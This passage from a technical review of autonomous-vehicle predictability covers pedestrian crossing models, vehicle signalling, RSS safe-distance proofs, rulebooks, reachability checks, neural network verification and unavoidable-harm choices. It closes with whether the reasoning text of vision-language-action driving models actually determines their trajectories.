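The two properties can conflict at the crosswalk. The vehicle is again 25 metres away at 30 km/h, and it is going to stop. It could hold its speed for 0.9 seconds and then brake at 2 metres per second squared, stopping at the edge of the crosswalk. Someone who knew that it would stop might expect this, because it wastes no time. But for those 0.9 seconds the vehicle moves as it would if it were going to drive through, so a pedestrian who at first thought the probability of a stop was 0.50 would still think so.

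The vehicle could instead brake at the same rate immediately and stop 7.6 metres short. Suppose that after 0.9 seconds this motion has an extra cost of 0.5 if the goal is to stop, because of the delay, and 2 if the goal is to drive through, because the vehicle would have to regain its speed. The pedestrian would then assign a stop a probability of $e^{-0.5}/(e^{-0.5}+e^{-2}) = 0.82$. Early braking is more legible, but its predictability score is 39 per cent lower, since $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$.

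In some situations, the legibility formula keeps giving higher scores to more exaggerated trajectories, even after observers start to think the robot is broken or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the trajectory's cost at a level they find by testing with people. People can misread vehicles in a similar way. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), some participants thought a yielding vehicle had malfunctioned.

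Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction between legible and predictable motion on 432 people online, who watched a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two neighbouring objects. People identified the target sooner from the legible motion, which exaggerated the reach towards it, than from the predictable motion, which was direct. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, they averaged 6.75 with the legible motion and 5.73 with the predictable one, while random guessing would have earned 2.5. People also found the direct motion closer to what they expected from the dot and the human, but not from HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would move, each described a different path. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time.

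An efficient path is therefore predictable only if observers share the designer's idea of efficiency. A driverless car is probably easier to predict than HERB, since it looks and moves much like other cars. But a pedestrian who notices the sensors on its roof may expect it to behave differently.

### How a pedestrian decides to cross

Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, model when people step into the road as well as whether they do. Psychologists developed drift-diffusion models for simple laboratory choices. In this version, a pedestrian accumulates noisy evidence that she can cross, and she goes when the evidence reaches a threshold. The evidence $A$ changes at the rate

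$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\alpha A(t) + s(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

where $s(t)$ is the evidence from what she sees at that moment, $\varepsilon(t)$ is random noise, and $-\alpha A(t)$ makes old evidence fade.

What she sees enters the model as an adjusted time to arrival. The unadjusted time, $\tau$, is the vehicle's distance $D$ divided by its speed. The model adds three terms:

$$\bar{\tau} = \tau + \beta_D\left(\frac{D}{v'} - \tau\right) + \beta_{\dot\tau}(\dot\tau + 1) + \beta_H H$$

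The $\beta_D$ term reflects a tendency to cross more readily in front of a distant vehicle than a near one, even if both would arrive at the same time. Pekkanen and colleagues suggest that people expect a typical speed $v'$, which the model sets at 50 km/h, so a slower vehicle seems closer in time than it is. The $\beta_{\dot\tau}$ term is zero at constant speed, when $\tau$ falls by one second every second ($\dot\tau = -1$), and positive when the vehicle brakes. The last term adds a fixed amount while an explicit signal is on ($H = 1$). The evidence from the scene is $s = \arctan(m(\bar\tau - \bar\tau'))$, which favours crossing when $\bar\tau$ is above a critical value $\bar\tau'$. The arctangent limits how fast the evidence can grow.

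The researchers' fitted values can be applied to the vehicle 25 metres away travelling at 30 km/h. Its unadjusted time to arrival is 3.0 seconds, and the critical value is 1.64 seconds.

| What the vehicle does | Adjusted time to arrival |
|---|---|
| Holds its speed | 2.1 s |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | 2.5 s |
| Holds its speed and flashes its headlights | 3.0 s |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² and flashes its headlights | 3.5 s |

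The values come from two experiments. In the first, 20 people wearing virtual reality headsets stood at a zebra crossing while a car approached at 25 or 50 km/h, between 2.3 and 6.9 seconds away. The car either held its speed or braked to a stop 4 or 8 metres from them, and they pressed a button to cross. The model's forecasts of average crossing time were off by 0.22 seconds when the car held its speed and 0.47 seconds when it yielded. The model fit the data clearly worse without its distance and braking terms. When the car braked harder and stopped farther away, people also crossed earlier than the change in arrival time could explain. This supports braking early and visibly to show an intention to yield.

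Most people either crossed early or waited until the car had almost stopped. In the model, this happens because a braking car is still getting closer, so its time to arrival keeps falling for a while. For the vehicle that stops 7.6 metres short, the unadjusted time to arrival falls from 3.0 to 2.8 seconds, and it rises above 4 seconds only about three seconds after braking begins. A pedestrian who doesn't go at once therefore has little more reason to cross, by this measure, until the vehicle is moving very slowly.

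In the second experiment, 40 people walked across a road in a room-sized simulator, between two approaching cars. For half of them, the second car sometimes flashed its headlights three times as it began to brake. Pekkanen and colleagues kept the values from the first experiment, but fitted the effect of the flash and adjusted how early a pedestrian treats a car as having passed. The flash had the same effect as 0.94 seconds of extra time to arrival. The average error was 0.44 seconds for yielding cars without the flash and 0.52 seconds with it.

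That is a good result for a model fitted mostly to data from people pressing a button in a different simulator. But the model has faults that matter for safety. It predicts some crossings into short gaps that almost no participant accepted, and it uses the same values for everyone, so it can't identify unusually bold or timid pedestrians. The fitted values also depend strongly on one another, so each value is approximate, as is the table above.

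Other models may forecast pedestrian crossings as well as accumulation models do, or better. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. It cites a 2025 comparison by Tian and others, who reused an accumulation model of crossing without refitting it. That model matched the data in fewer conditions than one in which pedestrians choose using a perceptual threshold. Most of the 28 publications did not test their models on new data. The reviewers disclose that 23 of the publications have at least one of them as a co-author.

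### Lights, displays and wrong signals

The headlight flashes in the second experiment affected participants' decisions from the first block of trials, even though nobody had told them what the flashes meant. British drivers commonly flash their headlights to give way. Another group saw a slowly pulsing light band, which had a much smaller effect. Tran and colleagues similarly describe lights in general as abstract signals that pedestrians have to learn.

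Reviews mostly agree that a vehicle should signal its own state or intention and not tell pedestrians to cross. An instruction that is safe for one pedestrian may endanger another who steps into a lane where a different car isn't stopping. There is less agreement about whether vehicles need external displays. Supporters argue that a display can replace eye contact and correct a misreading of the vehicle's motion. Critics reply that pedestrians rely on the motion anyway and that displays compete for their attention. Tran and colleagues find that virtual reality studies tend to give clear results in favour of displays, while tests with physical prototypes and hidden drivers give more mixed results. Studies in real traffic often rely on people's ratings instead of measuring how fast or how accurately people respond.

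In the study of shared spaces, participants trusted the vehicles significantly more when the vehicles showed their intended path (p < 0.001). But nine participants had trouble interpreting the display quickly when a vehicle changed what it was doing, which is when a forecast is most useful.

A wrong signal can be worse than none. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) cites earlier research in which simple messages increased overtrust when the vehicle made a mistake or the display malfunctioned. The crossing model suggests how large the effect could be. In the table, a vehicle that flashes but keeps going has an adjusted time to arrival of 3.0 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for one that brakes without flashing. A pedestrian in the model is therefore more likely to step in front of the vehicle that isn't stopping. Pekkanen and colleagues didn't test this, because every flash in their experiment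 accompanied real braking. Real pedestrians might notice the contradiction, and would probably trust the signal less after seeing a few false ones.

Companies differ in how their vehicles signal to people outside. According to Tran and colleagues, the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on the vehicle's motion, while Zoox, an American company, uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. Waymo introduced a roof display in 2020, at first to help riders find their car. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself, but a pedestrian still has to work out from the car's motion whether it will stop.

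### Measuring surprise

The simplest measure of how well a vehicle met an observer's expectations is surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the observer gave beforehand to what the vehicle did. Suppose a driver sees a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk and thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance that the vehicle ahead will brake. If it brakes, the surprisal is 1 bit. On an empty street she might put the chance at 1 in 1,000, and the same braking would have a surprisal of about 10 bits.

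Another measure, Bayesian surprise, is the size of the change in the observer's beliefs:

$$\sum_G P_{\text{after}}(G)\,\log_2 \frac{P_{\text{after}}(G)}{P_{\text{before}}(G)}$$

In the earlier example, early braking raised the pedestrian's estimate of the probability that the vehicle would stop from 0.50 to 0.82, a Bayesian surprise of 0.31 bits. This surprise is useful, because motion that never changed an uncertain pedestrian's beliefs would give her no information about whether the vehicle was going to stop. Simply minimising Bayesian surprise would therefore make the vehicle less legible.

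Surprise also affects how quickly people react. Bontje and colleagues describe a 2024 collision-avoidance study by Engström and others, in which drivers' response times depended on the accumulation of surprising evidence. A fixed reaction time did not capture this effect. The study is weaker evidence for the accumulation model itself, because the researchers fitted it to response times that another model had generated.

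Every surprise score depends on where the expectations come from. If an engineer estimates them from recordings of human drivers, the score measures how far the vehicle departs from human driving. If she estimates them from the vehicle's own past behaviour, the score measures how inconsistent the vehicle is. A vehicle that stops for everyone standing near a kerb could score high on the first measure and low on the second.

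### Crashes from behind

Unexpected braking is most dangerous for the driver behind. She may not see the pedestrian the vehicle is stopping for, so braking that makes sense from the kerb can surprise her. In the research that Bontje and colleagues review, following drivers respond largely to looming, the growing size of the vehicle ahead in their field of view. Markkula and others found in 2016 that drivers in rear-end conflicts braked in response to looming, not after a fixed delay. The evidence on brake lights is mixed. They affected the fit of one model of braking but made no measurable contribution in another.

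How hard the vehicle brakes matters, as well as whether the driver behind expects it to brake. Suppose she is 12 metres behind, both vehicles are travelling at 30 km/h, and she can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the vehicle ahead brakes just as hard, she has to start braking within 1.4 seconds to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, she has 2.8 seconds.

When a human driver runs into the back of a driverless vehicle, unexpected braking is a plausible cause, but the crash alone doesn't prove it, because the vehicle may have been standing at a red light for ten seconds. Finding the human driver legally at fault doesn't rule out unexpected braking, because a driver can be at fault for following too closely even if the vehicle ahead had no good reason to brake.

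The share of crashes in which another driver hits the vehicle from behind is particularly misleading. For example, human-driven cars might have 100 crashes over a certain distance, including 25 in which they are hit from behind. If a driverless fleet covers the same distance and avoids two thirds of the other 75 crashes, but is still hit from behind 25 times, it has 50 crashes in total. The share rises from 25 to 50 per cent, although the risk of being hit from behind is unchanged.

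Rates per mile avoid this problem, but only if both groups drove on similar streets and reported crashes in the same way. A company that reports every scratch will seem to have more rear-end crashes than human drivers who report only serious damage. If driverless vehicles had a higher rate in a fair comparison, that would suggest that something about how they drive contributes to the crashes. To identify braking as the cause, investigators would also need to know how hard each vehicle braked, what reason for braking the driver behind could see, and how closely that driver was following.

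With those records, an engineer could replay each crash in simulation, make the driverless vehicle brake later or more gently, and see whether the driver behind would still have hit it. The result would depend on how the simulation models that driver. Bontje and colleagues describe one looming model that braked too early behind stationary vehicles, and another that braked later than real drivers did in near-crashes. Crash reports also leave out the cases in which a surprised driver stopped in time, so they can't show how often the vehicles surprise people.

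### Driving like people or being consistently cautious

One view is that driverless vehicles should drive as people do, because other road users already know what to expect from human drivers. The headlight flash supports this view, since it worked without instruction. The crossing experiments also suggest that unusual caution can confuse people. For a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h, the fitted model subtracts 0.9 seconds from the time to arrival, because pedestrians expect the vehicle to be going faster. If a cautious vehicle approaches more slowly than pedestrians are used to, they may wait even when they have time to cross.

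People can learn to expect cautious driving if it is consistent. Some human drivers stop for a waiting pedestrian while others drive on, so a vehicle that copied them would also copy their inconsistency. In the formula for legibility, experience changes $P(G)$, the probability an observer assigns to each goal before the vehicle does anything. A pedestrian who has seen these vehicles yield 19 times out of 20 might start with a probability of 0.95 that the next one will stop, instead of 0.50. She could then predict the stop before the vehicle began to brake.

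A road user can learn how driverless vehicles behave only if she recognises them, meets them often, and finds that different companies' vehicles behave alike. Tran and colleagues call for research on recognisability and for long-term studies of how people's perceptions change. Most of the experiments described here involved short sessions, so they can't show how well people would learn. Learning is most plausible for residents of an area with a large fleet. It is much less plausible for a driver who is behind a driverless vehicle for the first time and has a second or two to react.

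A vehicle doesn't have to follow either view completely. It could yield to pedestrians more reliably than human drivers do and still brake with the timing and force that people expect from a car. Residents could learn when it yields, and the driver behind wouldn't have to learn anything new about how it brakes.

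## Rules and proofs that limit behaviour in advance

A prediction of a single action can fail whenever the scene changes. A weaker claim, such as that the vehicle will always keep enough distance to stop, can remain true despite such changes. It limits the vehicle's actions without specifying which one it will take, and it can cover situations that nobody imagined during development, as long as they meet the claim's assumptions.

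### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of such limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argued that test driving can't give the same assurance. To show that its cars cause no more than one death per billion hours, a company would need to drive them about 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning software.

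RSS turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, into formulas. Suppose one car follows another and both travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The front car could brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. The rear car needs 0.5 seconds to respond, and might still be accelerating at up to 2 metres per second squared during that time. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more. The safe distance is the smallest gap that prevents a collision even in the worst combination of these values:

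- During the response time $\rho$, the rear car covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 = 10 + 0.25$ metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- It then needs $21^2/(2 \times 4) = 55.1$ metres to stop.
- The front car also moves forward while it brakes, by $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres.

The gap has to make up the difference:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+ \approx 40.4 \text{ m}$$

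The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula compares only the stopping points because, once the front car is slower than the rear car, it stays slower. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 40.4 metres in about two seconds. Most of that distance comes from assuming that the rear car may brake only half as hard as the front car. If both braked at 8 metres per second squared, 12.8 metres would be enough.

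### What the distance guarantees

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The rear car must then make the "proper response". It may accelerate within the limit for half a second, then must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again. Two cars can't collide without first entering a dangerous situation, and at the moment they enter it, the gap is still just large enough for the proper response to work. The dangerous situation ends with a safe gap or a stationary rear car, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. By induction, the rear car never hits the front car.

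The 2023 case study *Slow Down, Move Over* expresses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that cars following one another do not collide. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes the guarantee as covering only the next one or two seconds. A guarantee for the whole trip requires the assumptions to hold throughout.

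When there are several road users, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest. Pedestrians also have routes, which have priority on some roads. If the pedestrian at the crosswalk has priority and the values above apply, a vehicle at 30 km/h needs about 15 metres to be sure of stopping. From 25 metres, it can hold its speed for just over a second before RSS requires anything of it. If the pedestrian knew the rule, she could tell that the vehicle was still able to stop for her, but not when it would start to brake. If she had a red light, RSS would allow the vehicle to drive as though she would stay on the pavement.

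The guarantee depends on the values in the formula. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, it stops in five metres less, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 6 metres per second. A developer could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but the safe distance would grow to 65 metres and traffic would hardly flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that where RSS draws the boundary between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

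Accurate measurements matter as much. If the front car is travelling at 18 metres per second but the sensors report 20, the true safe distance is 45.1 metres, and the rear car will treat a gap almost five metres too short as safe.

RSS guarantees that a vehicle won't be responsible for a collision, where being responsible means having failed to make the proper response. It can't guarantee that the vehicle will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it drive into it. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that this definition can blame a vehicle that helped other road users by departing from the proper response.

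### Ranking rules that conflict

A vehicle can't always obey every rule. Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and Rus (2018) point out in *Planning and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* that it may have to break one to get past an illegally parked car. Developers can still specify which rules it should break first.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, specified how its cars should behave. A rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. The score for a 45 km/h speed limit might be the time the car spends above it, so that if the car has to speed, it does so as briefly as possible. A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it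 scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it scores better.

Suppose a stationary car blocks part of the lane. A driverless vehicle can stay in its lane and pass too close, or cross the line and leave enough space. A rulebook may rank getting past the obstacle above both lane keeping and clearance without ranking those two against each other. An engineer can then predict that the vehicle won't wait behind the obstacle, but not which way it will pass. Censi and colleagues tried both ways of completing the ranking on a Renault Zoe. The planned path stayed in the lane when lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the line when clearance did, as anyone who had read the ranking could have predicted. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives every rule a definite priority from the start, so the software can compare any two trajectories.

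A ranking of rules gets harder to read as it grows. The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". Priorities can also depend on the circumstances. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above staying on the correct side of the road. To predict what a vehicle with such priorities will do, an engineer also has to know how its software has classified the situation.

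A computer can score some rules only after someone has decided, for example, what scares a cow or how much clearance is enough. Censi and colleagues suggest learning values such as the minimum clearance from data, so that the car adapts to local habits. That may make it drive more naturally, but people can no longer find the value by reading a rule that an engineer wrote.

A strict ranking can also produce absurd decisions. If clearance ranks above progress and the rule requires one metre, a vehicle with 99 centimetres to spare would wait behind a parked van until the van moved. A planner that adds up penalties, like the ship's planner described earlier, would eventually pass with one centimetre too little clearance. But its engineers would find it harder to say in advance which rules it would never break to satisfy others.

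### Reachable sets and fallback manoeuvres

Rules about collisions require some assumption about what other people will do. Software can calculate a pedestrian's reachable set, which contains every position she could occupy at a given time, instead of forecasting one path for her. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes the usual safety check, in which the software calculates where the vehicle could be, allowing for disturbances and uncertain measurements, and tests whether any of those positions overlap with anything it must avoid.

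If a pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, she will be within 2 metres of where she started after one second, and within 6 metres after three. If the vehicle always stays outside the circle she could have reached by that moment, it can't hit her, whether or not she crosses, as long as she doesn't exceed that speed.

The circle soon covers the whole road, so a vehicle that planned far ahead in this way would have to slow down for everyone on the pavement. Researchers therefore restrict the set to lawful behaviour. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting property "legal safety": the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The guarantee does not cover someone who steps out against a red light.

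The software doesn't have to check as far ahead if the vehicle always has a safe fallback manoeuvre. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains the procedure. The vehicle starts with a verified fallback, such as braking to a standstill. The planner proposes a trajectory for the next step, and the software checks whether the vehicle could still make a safe fallback manoeuvre afterwards. If not, the planner changes the trajectory and tries again. If no trajectory passes, the vehicle carries out the fallback from the previous step.

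The check then only has to cover the time until the fallback ends, so harder braking shortens it. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h stops in 4.2 seconds if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and in 2.1 seconds at 4. The pedestrian's circle grows to a radius of 8.3 metres during the longer stop and 4.2 metres during the shorter one. Gentler braking would be more comfortable, but planning for it would make the vehicle overcautious. The 2018 paper uses 4 metres per second squared.

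The intended trajectory may change at the next step, but an engineer can also read the stored fallback to see what the vehicle will do if the planner finds no safe alternative.

*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, proposes checking each trajectory during the drive because there are too many possible traffic situations to verify beforehand. The calculation has to be fast, since a planner may replace its trajectory 20 times a second. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) reports that a general-purpose algorithm took 64 seconds to prove one planned trajectory safe among six other vehicles. More specialised methods can work in a moving car. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated this in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *Online Verification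 of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014). Their guarantee covers only the uncertainties and behaviours in their model.

### Checking a learned planner

The reachability check uses only the trajectory and the surrounding objects, so it doesn't matter how the planner arrived at the trajectory. Developers can put the check between a learned policy and the vehicle's controls to reject or replace unsafe trajectories. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model chooses the driving actions. Other software calculates which trajectories would carry out each action within the traffic rules, and keeps a fallback ready. An engineer can then state limits on the vehicle's behaviour without understanding the language model.

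A passenger may notice the safety layer only when it replaces the learned policy's trajectory. If the screen has already shown that trajectory, the vehicle will not do what the screen showed. Developers could reduce such surprises by displaying a trajectory only after it has passed the safety check, and by counting how often the layer replaces one.

Perception errors are more serious, because the safety layer can't protect anyone the perception system misses. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines a recorded drive in which a perception system missed a car ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. To avoid the car by braking alone, the vehicle would have had to brake at 10 metres per second squared or more, though a gentle lane change would also have worked. A safety layer that relied on the same perception system would have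 required neither manoeuvre. For 24 frames of the drive, the system also reported an object that wasn't there. To avoid it, the vehicle would have had to brake moderately for no reason, which could surprise the driver behind.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend that at least two independent sensing systems be able to detect every object. This helps if the systems fail at different times, but both might fail in fog or miss an unusual vehicle. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of published guarantees, found that researchers often don't fully specify their assumptions about perception and sensing. Without those details, an engineer can't tell in which weather, or at what distance, a vehicle's safety proof applies.

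### Proving properties of a neural network

Researchers have also tried to prove limits on neural networks directly. A proof of this kind covers a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$:

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x) \in Y$$

For a network that recognises traffic signs, $X$ might contain every image that differs from a given photograph of a stop sign by at most a small amount in each pixel, and $Y$ might be the answer "stop sign". The software proves the statement, finds a counterexample (an image in $X$ that the network gets wrong), or runs out of time. A proof covers every image in $X$, whereas testing a million of them could still miss one that the network gets wrong.

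Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A tiny network with two of them shows how a proof works. Let $x$ be a number that rises as a pedestrian gets closer, and let the network brake at

$$b = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-2)$$

metres per second squared. The engineer wants to prove that it always brakes at 1 or more when $x$ is between 1 and 5. A quick method calculates the range of each unit separately. The first lies between 1 and 5 and the second between 0 and 3, so $b$ lies somewhere between −2 and 5. This proves nothing, because the method ignores the fact that both units depend on the same $x$. The software can then split the problem. If $x$ is below 2, the second unit is off and $b = x$, which is at least 1. If $x$ is 2 or more, both units are on and $b = x - (x - 2) = 2$. The claim is true in both cases.

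One uncertain unit produced two cases, so 300 uncertain units could produce $2^{300}$, a number with 91 digits. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a straightforward solver may have to go through all of them. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, presents a solver that postpones splitting into cases for as long as possible. They tested it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, and reported that it could handle networks ten times as large as earlier methods could.

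Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but nobody knows a method that always finds one, or rules one out, in a reasonable time. Some networks may still be easy to verify, but engineers can't count on a proof for every network they build, even with much faster computers.

An annual competition gives an idea of the sizes of neural networks that researchers now try to verify. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools for the following year. The driving-related problems in 2026 included traffic-sign networks with 0.9 to 1.7 million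 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A group of networks that generate and assess camera images of a car ahead had between 500,000 and 68 million. A network's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool completed a proof about it. By comparison, vision-language-action models often have billions of parameters.

The number of inputs also affects how hard a network is to verify. The traffic-sign networks take up to 12,000 input values, but the image-generating networks take only five, including the distance to the car ahead, so the software has far fewer dimensions to search. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that formal verification depends on a precise mathematical statement of what a system should do, but nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. With an image generator, an engineer can instead define $X$ as every image that it produces for distances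 between, say, 10 and 20 metres. The proof then covers only those images, which may lack the glare, dirt or odd vehicles of a real street.

Even a complete proof about one output doesn't cover what happens after the vehicle moves and new images arrive. Some tools can verify simpler controllers over a period of time. Ladner and colleagues describe one, CORA, that can do this for a network controlling a car as it keeps a safe distance. For a large learned policy that drives from camera images, a safety layer is currently the more practical way to obtain a guarantee.

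### Choosing between harms in advance

If a collision is unavoidable, a vehicle may still be able to influence who gets hurt. Developers have months to decide what the vehicle should do, while a human driver has a fraction of a second to react, so some people conclude that programmers choose the victims in advance. They often compare this to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway tram from several people towards one. Censi and colleagues write that for a self-driving car these problems are "not idle philosophical speculations".

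Censi and colleagues tested how a rulebook's priorities affect a car that can't avoid a collision. They gave their planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it couldn't stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more time to slow down. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle faster than it would have hit the other one. The researchers say this second ranking captures the idea behind RSS. A developer who adopts it has therefore made a choice about harm, even if they never considered trolley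 problems.

In this example, the order of two rules determined which vehicle the car would hit, and anyone could have read that order beforehand. Censi and colleagues think engineers shouldn't decide that order. They want national or global regulations to set the most important priorities after a public debate.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which the federal transport ministry appointed, issued guidelines in 2017. They require a vehicle to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. In an unavoidable accident, it must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The Commission also rejected offsetting victims against one another, though it said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It concluded that developers can't standardise a genuine choice between one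 life and another, because so much depends on the particular situation. If a vehicle followed these guidelines, people would know in advance that it would hit a fence to avoid a person and that a pedestrian's age would make no difference, but they wouldn't know which of two people it would hit.

Critics reply that such situations hardly ever arise. The nuTonomy test had to make vehicles appear from nowhere and limit the car's braking to create one. If the car had braked at 8 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in under six metres. A vehicle that keeps its distance will face this choice mainly when something has already gone wrong, such as a missed object or a brake failure, when its estimates of who would be hurt may also be wrong.

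Developers may still influence these choices through training, despite the objection that no line of code in a learned policy compares one victim with another. Ilievski and colleagues note that rewards or cost functions guide the decisions of learned planners. A training penalty that depends only on the speed of impact favours the swerve in the nuTonomy test, while one that is much larger for collisions that are the vehicle's fault favours staying in the lane. The developer may have set either penalty with ordinary driving in mind.

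A network that only imitates human drivers may have no such penalty, and its training data will contain few unavoidable crashes. Its behaviour in such a crash is therefore a by-product of what it learned from other scenes. Nobody chose that behaviour, but it may still favour some people over others. If the network detects small pedestrians later than tall ones, for example, children will bear more of the risk. Developers can look for such differences by replacing an adult with a child in a simulated crash and checking whether the trajectory changes. If it does, the policy may be breaking the Commission's rule on age. Finding no change in a thousand simulated crashes is good evidence, but not proof, that the policy treats adults and children alike in similar scenes.

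## Driving models that write reasons, and whether the reasons steer the car

A safety layer can limit what a learned policy does without revealing why. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) write a short text about the scene before they output a trajectory. At the crosswalk, this reasoning trace might be "Slow down to yield to the pedestrian." The network might have produced the same trajectory after a different text, or after none, so the trace may not explain the decision, even though it is in plain language and comes from the same network before the vehicle acts.

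### From images to text to trajectory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token based on everything in its input, then adds that token to the input. A VLA does the same, but its input also contains camera images, and usually the vehicle's recent motion and a route instruction. Once the text is complete, the model produces the vehicle's positions for the next few seconds. AutoVLA, Alpamayo and ORION, the models that researchers have examined most closely, produce these positions in different ways.

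AutoVLA's vocabulary includes both words and action tokens, which stand for physical movements. When the text ends, it continues the same sequence by picking action tokens one after another. Its input for picking the first movement therefore includes both the images and the words "slow down".

Alpamayo, from the chip company NVIDIA, writes a single sentence that links a decision to a cause. A separate decoder then produces the trajectory by diffusion, refining random numbers step by step into a smooth path. As it does this, it attends to both the images and the sentence, combining numerical representations of the two and giving some parts more weight than others.

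ORION generates answers to three questions in turn, about the scene, the important objects and the right action, and adds each answer to its input. It then compresses the images and answers into a planning token, which is a list of numbers. Another component generates the trajectory from this token without receiving the words.

In all three designs, the text and the trajectory come from the same run of the model. If a vehicle replans several times a second, the text appears only a fraction of a second before the trajectory, too late for a passenger to read it first. The text can still explain braking in advance if the braking starts late in the trajectory, but the next run may contradict it. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *VLADriveBench* that Alpamayo's text sometimes switches between turning left and turning right from one step to the next.

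### Faithfulness as causal mediation

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. They define faithfulness as causal mediation. In a faithful model, the images affect the text, the text affects the action, and the images have no other way to affect the action. For a trace with a single step, the condition is

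$$p(a \mid do(z = z'),\, o) = p(a \mid z')$$

where $o$ is what the model observes, $z$ is its text and $a$ is its action. The notation $do(z = z')$ means that someone replaces the text with $z'$ and leaves everything else alone. If an engineer changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the vehicle has to turn right, whatever the cameras show.

None of the three designs guarantees this, because in each of them information from the images can reach the trajectory without passing through the text. Suppose that a model's braking, in metres per second squared, is

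$$b = 0.4\,T + 1.6\,V$$

where $T$ is 1 if the text calls for yielding to a pedestrian and $V$ is 1 if the images contain one. When a pedestrian is present, the model writes about her and brakes at 2. When the road is empty, it does neither. The text and the braking always agree, so someone who only watched the model drive would think that the text controlled the brakes. But if an engineer deletes the pedestrian from the text and leaves her in the images, the braking falls only from 2 to 1.6. The text carries 20 per cent of the pedestrian's effect, and the rest bypasses it.

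Complete mediation may be unrealistic. "Stop for the pedestrian" doesn't give the distance to the crossing or the angle of the road, so a decoder given only this sentence couldn't plan a good stop. A more realistic requirement is that the text determine the manoeuvre, with the images used to work out the exact trajectory.

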